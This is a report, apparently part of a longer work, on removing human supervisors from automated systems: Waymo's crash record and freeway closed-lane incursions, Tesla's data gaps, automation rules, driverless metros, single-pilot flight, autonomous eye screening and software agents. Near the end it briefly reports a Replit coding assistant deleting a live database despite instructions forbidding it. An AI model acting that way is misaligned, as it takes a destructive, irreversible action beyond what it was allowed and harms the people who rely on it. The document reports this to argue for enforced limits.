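*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, reports larger reductions over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The largest was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had an injury crash rate 96% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%). Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types studied.

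Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, on a public data page. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes:

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

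Three serious crashes is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

The "expected" column is the human benchmark. To build it, Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes and mileage from the areas where the cars operate, kept only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and then made two adjustments.

One adjustment to the benchmark corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the benchmark includes 100 for every 68 in police records. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply it to the results for serious injuries or for crashes with airbag deployment.

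The other adjustment gives more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most. Crash rates are generally higher in dense districts, so a taxi fleet that works mainly downtown is compared with a higher benchmark than the city average. This is reasonable, but it makes the results for individual cities sensitive to how well the adjustment works.

In San Francisco, IIHS found a crash reduction of only 35%, its weakest result outside Austin, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, its best result in any city. The two studies count different crashes in different years, which could explain much of the gap. But Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than its human benchmark does. Its rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The differences between cities in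 Waymo's reported reductions therefore depend much more on the benchmark than on the cars.

IIHS and Waymo also both rely on the companies' own crash reports and on Waymo's mileage figures, so an error in the mileage would affect both results. Waymo lets anyone download the figures, which makes such an error easier to find. The agreement between their results is still good evidence that the cars crash less than people do on city streets, even if the exact percentage is uncertain.

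The improvement is weakest in rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars had 88 of these with injuries, nearly half of all their injury crashes, compared with 169 expected from human drivers. The table does not show which vehicle was in front. If other drivers are often running into Waymo's cars from behind, some of these crashes may result from cautious braking, and fallback behaviour that adds more unnecessary stops could cause more of them.

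Waymo also combines miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for firm statistics. But a long record can hide a recent change. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the filing on Waymo's school-bus recall, covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release. This suggests that an update introduced the fault, which would barely affect a total built up since 2020.

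### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It says its cars have not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. The arithmetic supports this. Human drivers average 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about three over 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had driven that distance without a fatal crash, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on their rate at 1.11 per 100 million, almost exactly the human rate.

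Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. One death raises the upper limit to about 1.7 per 100 million miles. Waymo counts three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal, unless it is still waiting for a police report on another. Three fatal crashes would raise the limit to about 2.9.

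None of this suggests that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than people, and the driver in San Francisco would have hit whatever was standing there. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark, because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts crashes differently. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the national method counts one crash in 200 miles, but a fleet that owns only one of the cars counts one crash in 100 miles. Most of a taxi fleet's crashes involve somebody else's vehicle in this way.

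Waymo illustrates the difference with national data for 2022, when there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crash rate with the first figure would make the fleet look about 1.8 times as bad as it is. The national death rate has the same problem, so a fair benchmark for fatal crashes would probably be somewhat higher than 1.09.

The best evidence on deaths is therefore indirect. Cars that are in far fewer serious crashes are probably in fewer fatal ones too, unless the crashes they fail to avoid are unusually deadly. A car driving at speed into a lane where people are working might cause such a crash.

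### Closed lanes and repairs that failed

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times between April and November 2026. The incidents fall into four groups, and Waymo took some action after each:

| Incursions | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix: six | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of and responded to closures |
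| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area: seven | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November: eight | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November: three | Suspended freeway driving and issued a recall |

The first two rows come from the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA. An internal committee reviewed the Phoenix incidents on 20 April, and the company responded with operational changes. These could help with roadworks known in advance, but in May seven cars drove between the cones of a visibly closed lane. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo updated the software and expanded what its remote assistants could do once a car had entered a construction zone.

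The November filing records that this was not enough. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing's description of the 6 November update, which was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Within days, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed. The quoted wording suggests that the update was meant to keep cars away from closures, which would not help a car that meets one anyway.

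Reports give different dates for this last group of incursions. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, says that three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, when the latest update could not yet have prevented it. According to Rivers, the recall documents put three incursions on 9 November, after the update. If both describe the same event, the recall documents are the better source.

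The next day, by both accounts, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves across the lanes to slow everyone behind it. The Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it.

### California's order and Waymo's reply

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permits for both its public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman attributed the decision to repeated incursions into places where construction workers were present, which he said had continued after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The order stays in force until Waymo shows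 that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The department has given no timetable.

Waymo emphasised that the Highway 101 incursion caused no injuries or collisions. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports, and also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where California's order does not apply. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, adds that the company would keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo has therefore brought back continuous human monitoring on freeways, where its software kept failing.

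On 19 November Waymo filed its recalls for closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of them. Waymo had finished the hand-signal repair on 6 November. At the end of the month it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, and its freeway service remained suspended.

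Reports give different numbers of recalled vehicles mainly because there were so many recalls. A recall in May covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). It followed an incident in San Antonio in which a car drove into a flooded lane during extreme weather, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). The June recall over construction zones covered 3,871 vehicles, which NHTSA (2026) confirmed in its letter to the company. Each November recall covered 4,488. The Machine Record cites a report that gives 3,871 for November, but this is almost certainly the June figure repeated by mistake.

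### Why the crash record and the order can both be right

Waymo's crash statistics and benchmark exclude freeways, where the company says its cars have driven too few miles for a separate comparison. The IIHS data end in 2024, before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. So a 95% reduction in serious crashes on city streets is not evidence about how the cars handle a coned-off lane at 65 mph.

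The department would have reason to act even if the cars had a good crash record on freeways, because most incursions into a closed lane do not end in a crash. If none of the 24 incursions hurt anyone, the chance of harm per incursion could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. The true chance is probably much lower, since many closed lanes have nobody standing in them. But 24 harmless incursions are too few to show that, and they are not independent, because groups of cars drove into the same closures.

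Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 23 million over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo has not said how many of those miles were on freeways, but if 10% were, there was roughly one incursion per 210,000 freeway miles, or about 480 per 100 million. At that rate, if more than one in 440 incursions killed somebody, the incursions alone would cause more deaths than human drivers do over the same distance.

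Neither Waymo nor the regulator has published the figures needed to replace these guesses. There is also no good human benchmark, because nobody counts how often people drive into closed lanes. Waymo's cars may enter them less often than human drivers do. Stopping freeway rides may also send passengers to human taxi drivers who crash more, in which case the order could cause deaths.

The department's main evidence is that the incursions kept recurring. They returned after the operational changes in April, after the software update in June, and probably after another update in November. Waymo had therefore been wrong repeatedly in expecting its repairs to work. Seven cars made the same mistake in one day in May, so the fault could also affect many cars at once.

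Waymo could reply by citing the RAND model on its data page, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a good argument for keeping the city service, which the order does not affect. It would apply to freeways only if the cars were already safer than human drivers there, which nobody has shown.

The risk to road workers is another reason for the department to be cautious. A lower average crash rate benefits passengers and other road users across the city, but the risk in a closed lane falls mainly on the few people working in it. Waymo says that it uses crash statistics to check past performance, and that it decides whether a release is safe enough in a separate safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. By that standard, the department needs to judge whether the safety case for freeways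 was sound, and the repeated incursions are strong evidence that it was not.

Judged by the five premises for removing the watcher, Waymo has good evidence that its failure rate is acceptable on city streets. On freeways, it could not show that its cars detected a closure they should not enter. Restricting the operational design domain to city streets is a much better response than ignoring the incursions or shutting down a service that seems to prevent injuries.

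### Tesla and the missing mileage

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to monitor it. In January 2026 it began giving some rides there with no employee on board, while other cars kept their monitors. Crash rates with and without a monitor would help show whether this was safe.

Public data are not sufficient to compare Tesla's driverless crash record with Waymo's. Both companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but no federal rule requires a company to publish its mileage or to say how much of it had a human driver. IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily provides its driverless mileage. Tesla also had its descriptions of crashes in 2025 withheld from the public database as confidential business information, so outsiders could not apply the filter that IIHS applied to Waymo's reports.

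An invented example shows how misleading a raw count can be. Suppose a fleet files 20 crash reports over a million miles:

- Compared with the human rate of 4.0 police-reportable crashes per million miles, the fleet appears to be five times as bad as human drivers.
- If only 22% of the reports describe crashes that a person would have reported, as in the IIHS sample, the fleet's rate is 4.4, close to the human one.
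- If monitors were also on board for 900,000 of those miles and prevented half of the crashes that would otherwise have happened, the same cars would crash about eight times per million miles without them, or twice as often as people.

The 20 reports are compatible with all three conclusions. Critics who quote the raw rate and supporters who quote the filtered rate are both guessing at the crash rate without a monitor, which is the rate that matters.

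A fleet that has only recently removed its human monitors has also driven too few miles without them to reveal much about its safety. Human drivers would average 0.4 police-reportable crashes over 100,000 miles, so a clean record over that distance is to be expected even from a driverless car somewhat worse than a human driver. Tesla's published statistics on customers who use its driver-assistance software do not measure how safely the cars drive unmonitored, because those customers are supposed to watch the road throughout.

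Remote staff further complicate the comparison. Tesla's remote operators can take direct control at low speed as a last resort, whereas Waymo's assistants normally only give advice. If a remote operator drives a stuck car into a fence, the crash is evidence about Tesla's service but provides little evidence about its driving software. Crashes that remote operators prevent are even harder to account for because they produce no crash report. Tesla may have had good evidence for removing the monitors, but it has not published enough for anyone else to check.

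### What the rules require before the watcher leaves

The UN's vehicle regulations, which Europe and Japan apply but the United States does not, require official approval before a manufacturer can sell a system that lets the driver stop watching the road. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, roughly at level 3. The system must keep checking, for instance from head or eye movements, that the driver is available to take over. After it signals the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds for a response before it begins to stop the car. In experiments, drivers took over in 2.7 seconds on average, but took much longer under some conditions.

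The regulation also sets performance tests. When another vehicle cuts in front, the system has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, in metres per second. The first term is the distance needed to shed that speed by braking at 6 m/s², which is v²/(2 × 6), divided by the closing speed. The second allows 0.35 seconds for a reaction. A car closing at 10 m/s therefore has to avoid the crash if it has more than about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of roughly 12 metres.

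Engineers can check a requirement like this precisely on a test track because they know in advance what a cut-in looks like. A requirement for handling an unusual arrangement of cones is much harder to write. Regulation 157 largely avoids the problem by listing road construction and approaching emergency vehicles among the events for which the system should hand over to the driver. A driverless taxi has no driver to hand over to, and Waymo's cars had trouble in both situations.

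In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which is meant to cover vehicles with no driver. It relies less on fixed tests and requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, let the authorities audit how it manages safety, pass track and road tests, and keep monitoring and reporting after release. This seems better suited to novel inputs, since an assessor can ask how the car would recognise a closure it had never seen. However, Waymo already has a safety case, so having one is not enough, and the assessor must also be able to challenge the manufacturer's answers.

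California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. To test without a driver, a company needs, among other things, a communication link with a remote operator and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters. To deploy, it must define its operational design domain and certify that the car can reach a minimal risk condition if its automation fails. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. These rules set no maximum failure rate, and they rely heavily on the company's own tests and certifications. Their main strength is that the state can restrict a permit quickly, as it did in November.

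Texas, where Tesla removed its monitors, had no comparable permit for years. A 2025 law introduced state authorisation, but applicants obtain it largely by stating that their vehicles obey traffic law, carry a recording device and can reach a minimal risk condition. At federal level, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the safety standards. NHTSA does not approve the driving software before release, but investigates and can order a recall afterwards.

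In most of the United States, a company decides for itself when its evidence is good enough to remove the human supervisor, and the authorities find out later whether it was right. They therefore rely heavily on the reporting system. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, even though his institute's results for Waymo were favourable. Requiring every company to report separately its mileage with and without a human supervisor would cost very little and would make it possible to compare Tesla's record with Waymo's.

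Mileage alone would not have revealed the trouble with closed lanes. The federal reporting order covers only crashes, and Waymo's incursions in October and November involved none, so the crash database has no record of them. The details became public through recall filings, California's order and a driver's video. A regulator that wants to know whether cars detect situations they cannot handle would have to collect reports of such incursions too, even when nobody was in the lane.

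## Unattended trains, airliner crews and medical devices that decide alone

Rail, aviation and medicine have all had to look for ways to replace a person who was watching. Cities have accepted metro trains with no staff on board since the 1980s, in large part because these trains usually have the track to themselves, whereas a driverless taxi shares the road with construction crews and police officers. Aviation has moved more slowly. Large airliners still fly with two pilots, although manufacturers have proposed letting one of them sleep during part of the cruise. In medicine, US regulators in 2018 authorised a device that diagnoses an eye disease without a doctor checking the images.

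### Metro trains and closed tracks

Railway engineers rate a train's grade of automation (GoA) from 0 to 4. At GoA2 the train drives itself between stations, but a driver in the cab watches the track. At GoA3 the train has an attendant but no driver. At GoA4 it carries no staff, so the system has to handle departures, doors and emergencies.

By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one GoA4 line, up from 13 in 2000, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by UITP, the international public transport association. These lines totalled 2,279 km, about three-quarters more than in 2020, and made up 11% of the world's metro length.

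An unattended train runs on a closed track, in a tunnel, on a viaduct or behind fences, so it avoids most of what a driver would look out for, such as cyclists or unfamiliar arrangements of cones. On the Kanazawa Seaside Line, a small automated railway in Yokohama with rubber-tyred trains, wire loops along the track detect each train and transmit the speed limit, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021). Equipment on the train compares its speed with the limit and brakes if necessary. Station equipment sets the direction of travel and sends the departure command once the train doors and platform gates have closed. Dispatchers monitor the whole line from a control centre.

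People can still fall or climb onto the track from a platform. Community of Metros' *Enhancing Platform Safety without Platform Doors* gives an average of one track intrusion per million passenger journeys, so a line carrying 500,000 passengers a day would average one every two days. About 65% of intrusions are deliberate. Platform doors remove the risk, but they are expensive and hard to fit in existing stations, and 70% of the metros in the group have few or none. Some unattended lines, such as Vancouver's SkyTrain, instead use sensors that stop the trains when something enters the track.

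The safety record of GoA4 lines appears good but is hard to quantify. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study based on more than 30 industry interviews, describes a consistently high level of safety. RATP Dev runs metros commercially, so the study is weak evidence on its own. A simple comparison with older lines would also be misleading, because new unattended lines usually have platform doors and many older lines don't, which could account for much of the difference in safety.

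An automated train in Osaka malfunctioned in October 1993 and injured more than 200 passengers, according to Japan Today's *Driverless trains back on track in Yokohama with drivers*. In January 2022 an elderly woman died in hospital after a closing platform door caught her on Shanghai's Line 15, which runs at GoA4. The operator was still investigating the cause when Zhou (2022) reported the death in *Woman dies after incident at Shanghai metro*.

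### The Yokohama train that ran backwards

On the evening of 1 June 2019, a train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line left Shin-Sugita station in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board traced it to a single broken cable:

1. During an outbound trip that began at 19:15, the cable that carried the "outbound" command broke. Vibration had worn its insulation away against a steel edge. The motor controller had a memory of the last direction it received, so the train carried on outbound.
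2. The return trip used a separate "inbound" cable, which was intact. The controller now had "inbound" in its memory.
3. At Shin-Sugita, the station equipment commanded the train to switch to outbound. The broken cable carried no signal, so the controller kept the remembered direction.
4. The train reported that it had switched to outbound, because it took this information from a different circuit.
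5. The station equipment sent the departure command. The train accelerated towards the buffer and reached 25 km/h in eight seconds.

Nothing signalled the error for more than half an hour, and the memory function hid it for the rest of the outbound trip. The train had a backward-movement detector, but its designers had based it on ordinary trains rolling back on slopes. The detector worked only when the train had a direction command, so the broken cable disabled it too.

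The controller memory and the separate command cables had each worked well on other trains. Ordinary Japanese trains used motor controllers with the same kind of memory, but a missing direction command also blocked the command to apply power. The line's older trains sent the two commands through separate cables, but their controllers had no memory, so a broken cable would have left the train standing. The new trains had both features, and only that combination could send a train backwards.

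Nobody noticed this during design, partly because nobody clearly had the job of looking at the whole system. The railway thought the vehicle manufacturer was leading the design. The manufacturer said it could not understand all the functions of the automatic operating system and that equipment suppliers had kept some details secret.

Years of normal service had not revealed the problem either. This train had covered 522,000 km since 2013. If the other 15 or so trains of its type had covered similar distances, the fleet had run about 8 million km without this failure. Engineers could have found the problem much faster by disconnecting the cable and commanding the train to reverse. But they would have had to think of that test, and no unattended train was known to have run backwards before.

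A driver would probably have prevented the crash. If a driver had taken 2.7 seconds to react, the average for people taking over an automated car, the train would have been moving at about 8 km/h by then. Moderate braking would have stopped it after about 6 metres, roughly a quarter of the distance to the buffer. The investigators expected a train crew to catch this kind of fault, and concluded that an unattended system has to detect it by other means.

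The railway first resumed service with drivers on board. It ran about 60% of the usual number of trains, and they pulled away from stations more slowly. According to Japan Today, the company said at the time that it had found no problem in the line's operating system. The later investigation suggests this was wrong.

### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers argue that cockpit automation is now good enough for one pilot to fly alone during long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. New equipment, procedures and training would make up for the missing pilot. Long-haul flights could then carry fewer pilots, since many now carry extra ones so that each can rest.

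The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether flying with one pilot at the controls while the other rests would be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, compared the two arrangements in about 25 scenarios, including engine failures, fuel leaks and unruly passengers. The project drew on earlier studies, industry interviews, a large survey and two flight simulator experiments. In the experiments, the resting pilot was away for up to 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and be briefed.

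Incapacitation was the most obvious problem. In a 1971 study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could detect incapacitation as well as a second pilot does. Eye trackers may not work well with sunglasses or in changing light, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their bodies. Software could look for strange inputs, but a pilot may make no inputs for long periods in cruise. Cabin crew, which cargo flights often lack, could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they would take an average of 7.5 minutes to notice incapacitation, five times as long as a colleague in the next seat.

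The lone pilot may also fall asleep. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. This fits the older research on vigilance, since a pilot has very little to do during an uneventful cruise.

Workload was a problem mainly when something went wrong. In one experiment, pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower during the single-pilot period. In the other, a complex system failure could make workload very high, though crews varied a lot. A pilot who needs help can wake the other one, but people can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. Neither experiment showed that grogginess made crews perform worse, but both had few participants, and in the engine-fire test the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

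If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have only that long to wake, realise what had happened and put on a mask.

The third major problem was the loss of cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's decisions. In the experiments, one pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Software can check predictable tasks, such as whether a pilot has followed a checklist, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could check every decision.

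The researchers concluded that it is currently impossible to demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, which is a weaker claim than that the proposal is dangerous. They could not estimate how much the systems under development would help because manufacturers had not given them the details. That is a reasonable objection to treating the result as final, but the manufacturers could answer it by releasing those details.

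IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further and argues that automation cannot replace the second pilot without reducing safety. Both pilots and manufacturers have a financial interest in the outcome, since pilots could lose jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) describes strong opposition from pilots' unions and predicts that Airbus will continue its research.

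EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology in normal two-pilot flights first. This seems sensible, because the technology's performance can be compared with what the second pilot notices. If an incapacitation monitor misses a drowsy pilot whom the colleague notices, the airline can record the miss without anyone having depended on the monitor. But serious incapacitation is rare, so it may take a very large number of flights to show how well the monitor detects it.

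### An aircraft that landed itself

Garmin's Autoland, introduced in 2019, takes over a small aircraft when nobody on board can fly it. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces the planned landing by radio, lands and stops. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports the operator's account that Autoland activated on its own when the cabin pressure became unsafe. The system landed the aircraft near Denver with no injuries.

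The pilots were conscious and chose to let the system continue, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, although the automated radio messages indicated that they were incapacitated. The activation was still reasonable, because pilots can lose consciousness quickly without enough oxygen. But the landing is not evidence that Autoland can tell an incapacitated pilot from a healthy one. One success in one attempt is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%, so most of the evidence for the system has to come from its testing and certification.

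Automatic landing strengthens the manufacturers' case. If the only pilot at the controls of an airliner collapsed and the other could not take over, a similar system might save everyone on board. Airbus has tested an automated emergency diversion system on an A350. However, an airliner over an ocean can be hours from a runway, and much can change in that time. An automatic landing system also would not catch a bad decision by a pilot who is awake, which cross-checking is meant to do.

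### The eye test that needs no doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but treatment works much better if doctors find the damage early. IDx-DR, which US regulators authorised in 2018, lets a primary care clinic test for the damage without an eye specialist. A trained member of staff photographs both retinas, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to judge, the device gives no diagnosis, and the staff have to take new ones or refer the patient.

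Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the device in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and compared the device with experts who graded more detailed images. The device gave a result for 819 (96.1%) of the patients on whom it could be assessed. The main analysis covered these 819 patients, of whom 198 had more than mild disease.

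The device detected 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). At those rates, it would miss about 25 of the 198 patients with the disease and needlessly refer about 58 of the other 621. About one in 24 patients it cleared would have the disease.

Refusing to judge poor images protects patients from some bad diagnoses, but it works less well if many images are poor. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Emma Beede and colleagues, 2020) reports on a similar Google system in Thai clinics. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images, partly because nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough. As a result of the poor lighting, some patients had to travel to see a specialist.

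An algorithm can also perform differently on a new group of patients. Aaron Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, so a clinic could not assume that one product would perform as well as another, or as well as it had in an earlier trial.

More recent evidence from routine use is encouraging. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Arthur Brant and colleagues checked Google's system at 45 sites in Tamil Nadu. Experts reviewed images from roughly 4,500 patients, about 1% of those screened between 2019 and 2023. For severe disease, sensitivity was about 97% and specificity about 96%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the IDx-DR trial, because severe disease is easier to see.

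Random checks of this kind matter because ordinary care reveals the device's false alarms but not the cases it misses. A specialist will soon discover that a referred patient is healthy, but nobody examines a patient the device has cleared. A clinic could therefore wrongly conclude that the device never misses anything.

A 1% sample is still small for a local programme. If a programme screens 100,000 people a year and 5% have the disease, the sample would contain about 50 diseased patients. If the device's sensitivity fell from 97% to 90%, the number of misses in the sample would rise from one or two to about five, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Checking more of the patients the device was least sure about would help, but it would not catch mistakes the device was confident about.

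Regulators have not settled how much of this checking to require. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comments on how to measure how well AI medical devices perform in actual use, including how to detect when performance declines.

### How the three fields compare

| | Unattended metro | One pilot in the cruise | Autonomous eye test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How restricted the environment is | Very: closed track, often with platform doors | Partly: controlled airspace, but weather, illness and failures remain | Very: one disease, approved cameras, a check on image quality |
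| Whether a safe state is at hand | Usually: the train stops | Only after landing, which may take hours | Nearly always: a specialist examines the patient |
| How soon people discover an error | Often within seconds | At once if an alarm sounds, but possibly not until the other pilot returns | Weeks for a needless referral, a year or more for a missed disease |

Restricting the environment helps trains most, because a metro's designers can keep cars and cyclists off the track so that the train doesn't have to recognise them. But a closed track doesn't protect against faults inside the train, such as the broken cable in Yokohama. An eye clinic can restrict which camera its staff use and which patients they test, but it can't make every retina resemble the training images. Airlines have the least control, because a flight that leaves in good weather may still meet a storm.

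A train's safe state is also less certain than it seems. After an earthquake derailed an unattended train in Tokyo in 2021, a dispatcher turned the power back on about ten minutes later to move the train to a station, and sparks and smoke came from under the floor. Staff on board would probably have realised that the train had derailed. Referral is a very good safe state for an eye test, provided the patient can get an appointment. An aircraft in cruise has no comparable safe state, which is the strongest reason to be more cautious about removing the second pilot than about removing a train driver.

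The longer a fault goes undiscovered, the more people it can harm. In Yokohama, the dispatchers stopped the whole line the same evening, but a fault in a medical device can continue for much longer. If a programme tests 10,000 people a month, 5% of them have the disease, and a new camera lowers sensitivity by ten percentage points, the device will miss an extra 50 people each month. It could miss 600 extra people before the first of them return for their next annual test. The disease usually progresses slowly, so many of them would still have time for treatment, but the second test might miss them too if it used the same camera and software.

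## Software agents that work without step-by-step review

A software agent is a language model connected to tools for actions such as editing code, querying a database or issuing a refund. Many agents now take dozens of these actions without a person approving each one. Like the eye-test device, an agent can refer a doubtful case to a person, but it has no equivalent of a train's brakes, because stopping it does not undo its earlier actions and can leave a job half finished.

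Suppose an agent moves $5,000 between two accounts in two steps. If it halts after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the customer is worse off than if the agent had never started or had finished. Databases avoid this problem by grouping steps into transactions, which either complete as a whole or change nothing. Version control similarly lets programmers restore earlier versions of their code, but neither method can undo an email that a customer has already read.

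Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 agent actions taken through the company's public programming interface and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and it could not always distinguish real ones from tests. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones.

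Graceful degradation has to happen mostly before an irreversible step. An agent can draft an email or prepare a payment, then wait for a person to approve it. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, with permitted tools, prohibited actions and conditions for stopping. Separate software then enforces these limits, so the agent cannot override them. This resembles the Simplex design, in which a simple monitor restricts a complex controller.

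A written instruction to the agent is much weaker than such a limit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the assistant's account had lacked permission to delete the database, the deletion would have failed. But permissions can enforce only rules that ordinary software can check. For example, a program can block refunds above $500, but it can't easily tell whether a $300 refund is the right amount.

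### Four dimensions of agent reliability

The usual definition of reliability, the probability of correct performance under stated conditions, is hard to apply to these agents. An agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule, so what counts as a failure is unclear. Users can ask for almost anything, so the agent has no settled operational profile. The websites and tools it uses also keep changing.

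Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure four aspects of an agent's behaviour, which they collectively call reliability:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instruction |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will succeed |
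| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results |

For outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and find the share of successful runs, *p*. They then average this score over all tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)²

Suppose a customer makes the same refund request five times, and the agent correctly approves it three times and wrongly denies it twice. Then *p* is 0.6 and the score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Four successes out of five would score 0.36. Either five successes or five failures would score 1, because the score measures only whether the result is repeatable.

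Consistency distinguishes agents with the same average success rate. An agent that always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four has a consistency of 1. Its owner can give it those six tasks and do the rest by hand. An agent that completes each task in three runs out of five also succeeds 60% of the time, but its consistency is 0.04, and its owner can't safely leave any task to it.

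Five runs per task give only a rough estimate of consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average, although its long-run consistency is zero, because it would mostly succeed or mostly fail on some tasks by chance.

The robustness score is the same ratio to normal performance as for the delivery robots, with a cap of 1:

robustness = min(accuracy with the disturbance / normal accuracy, 1)

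An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests therefore scores 0.9.

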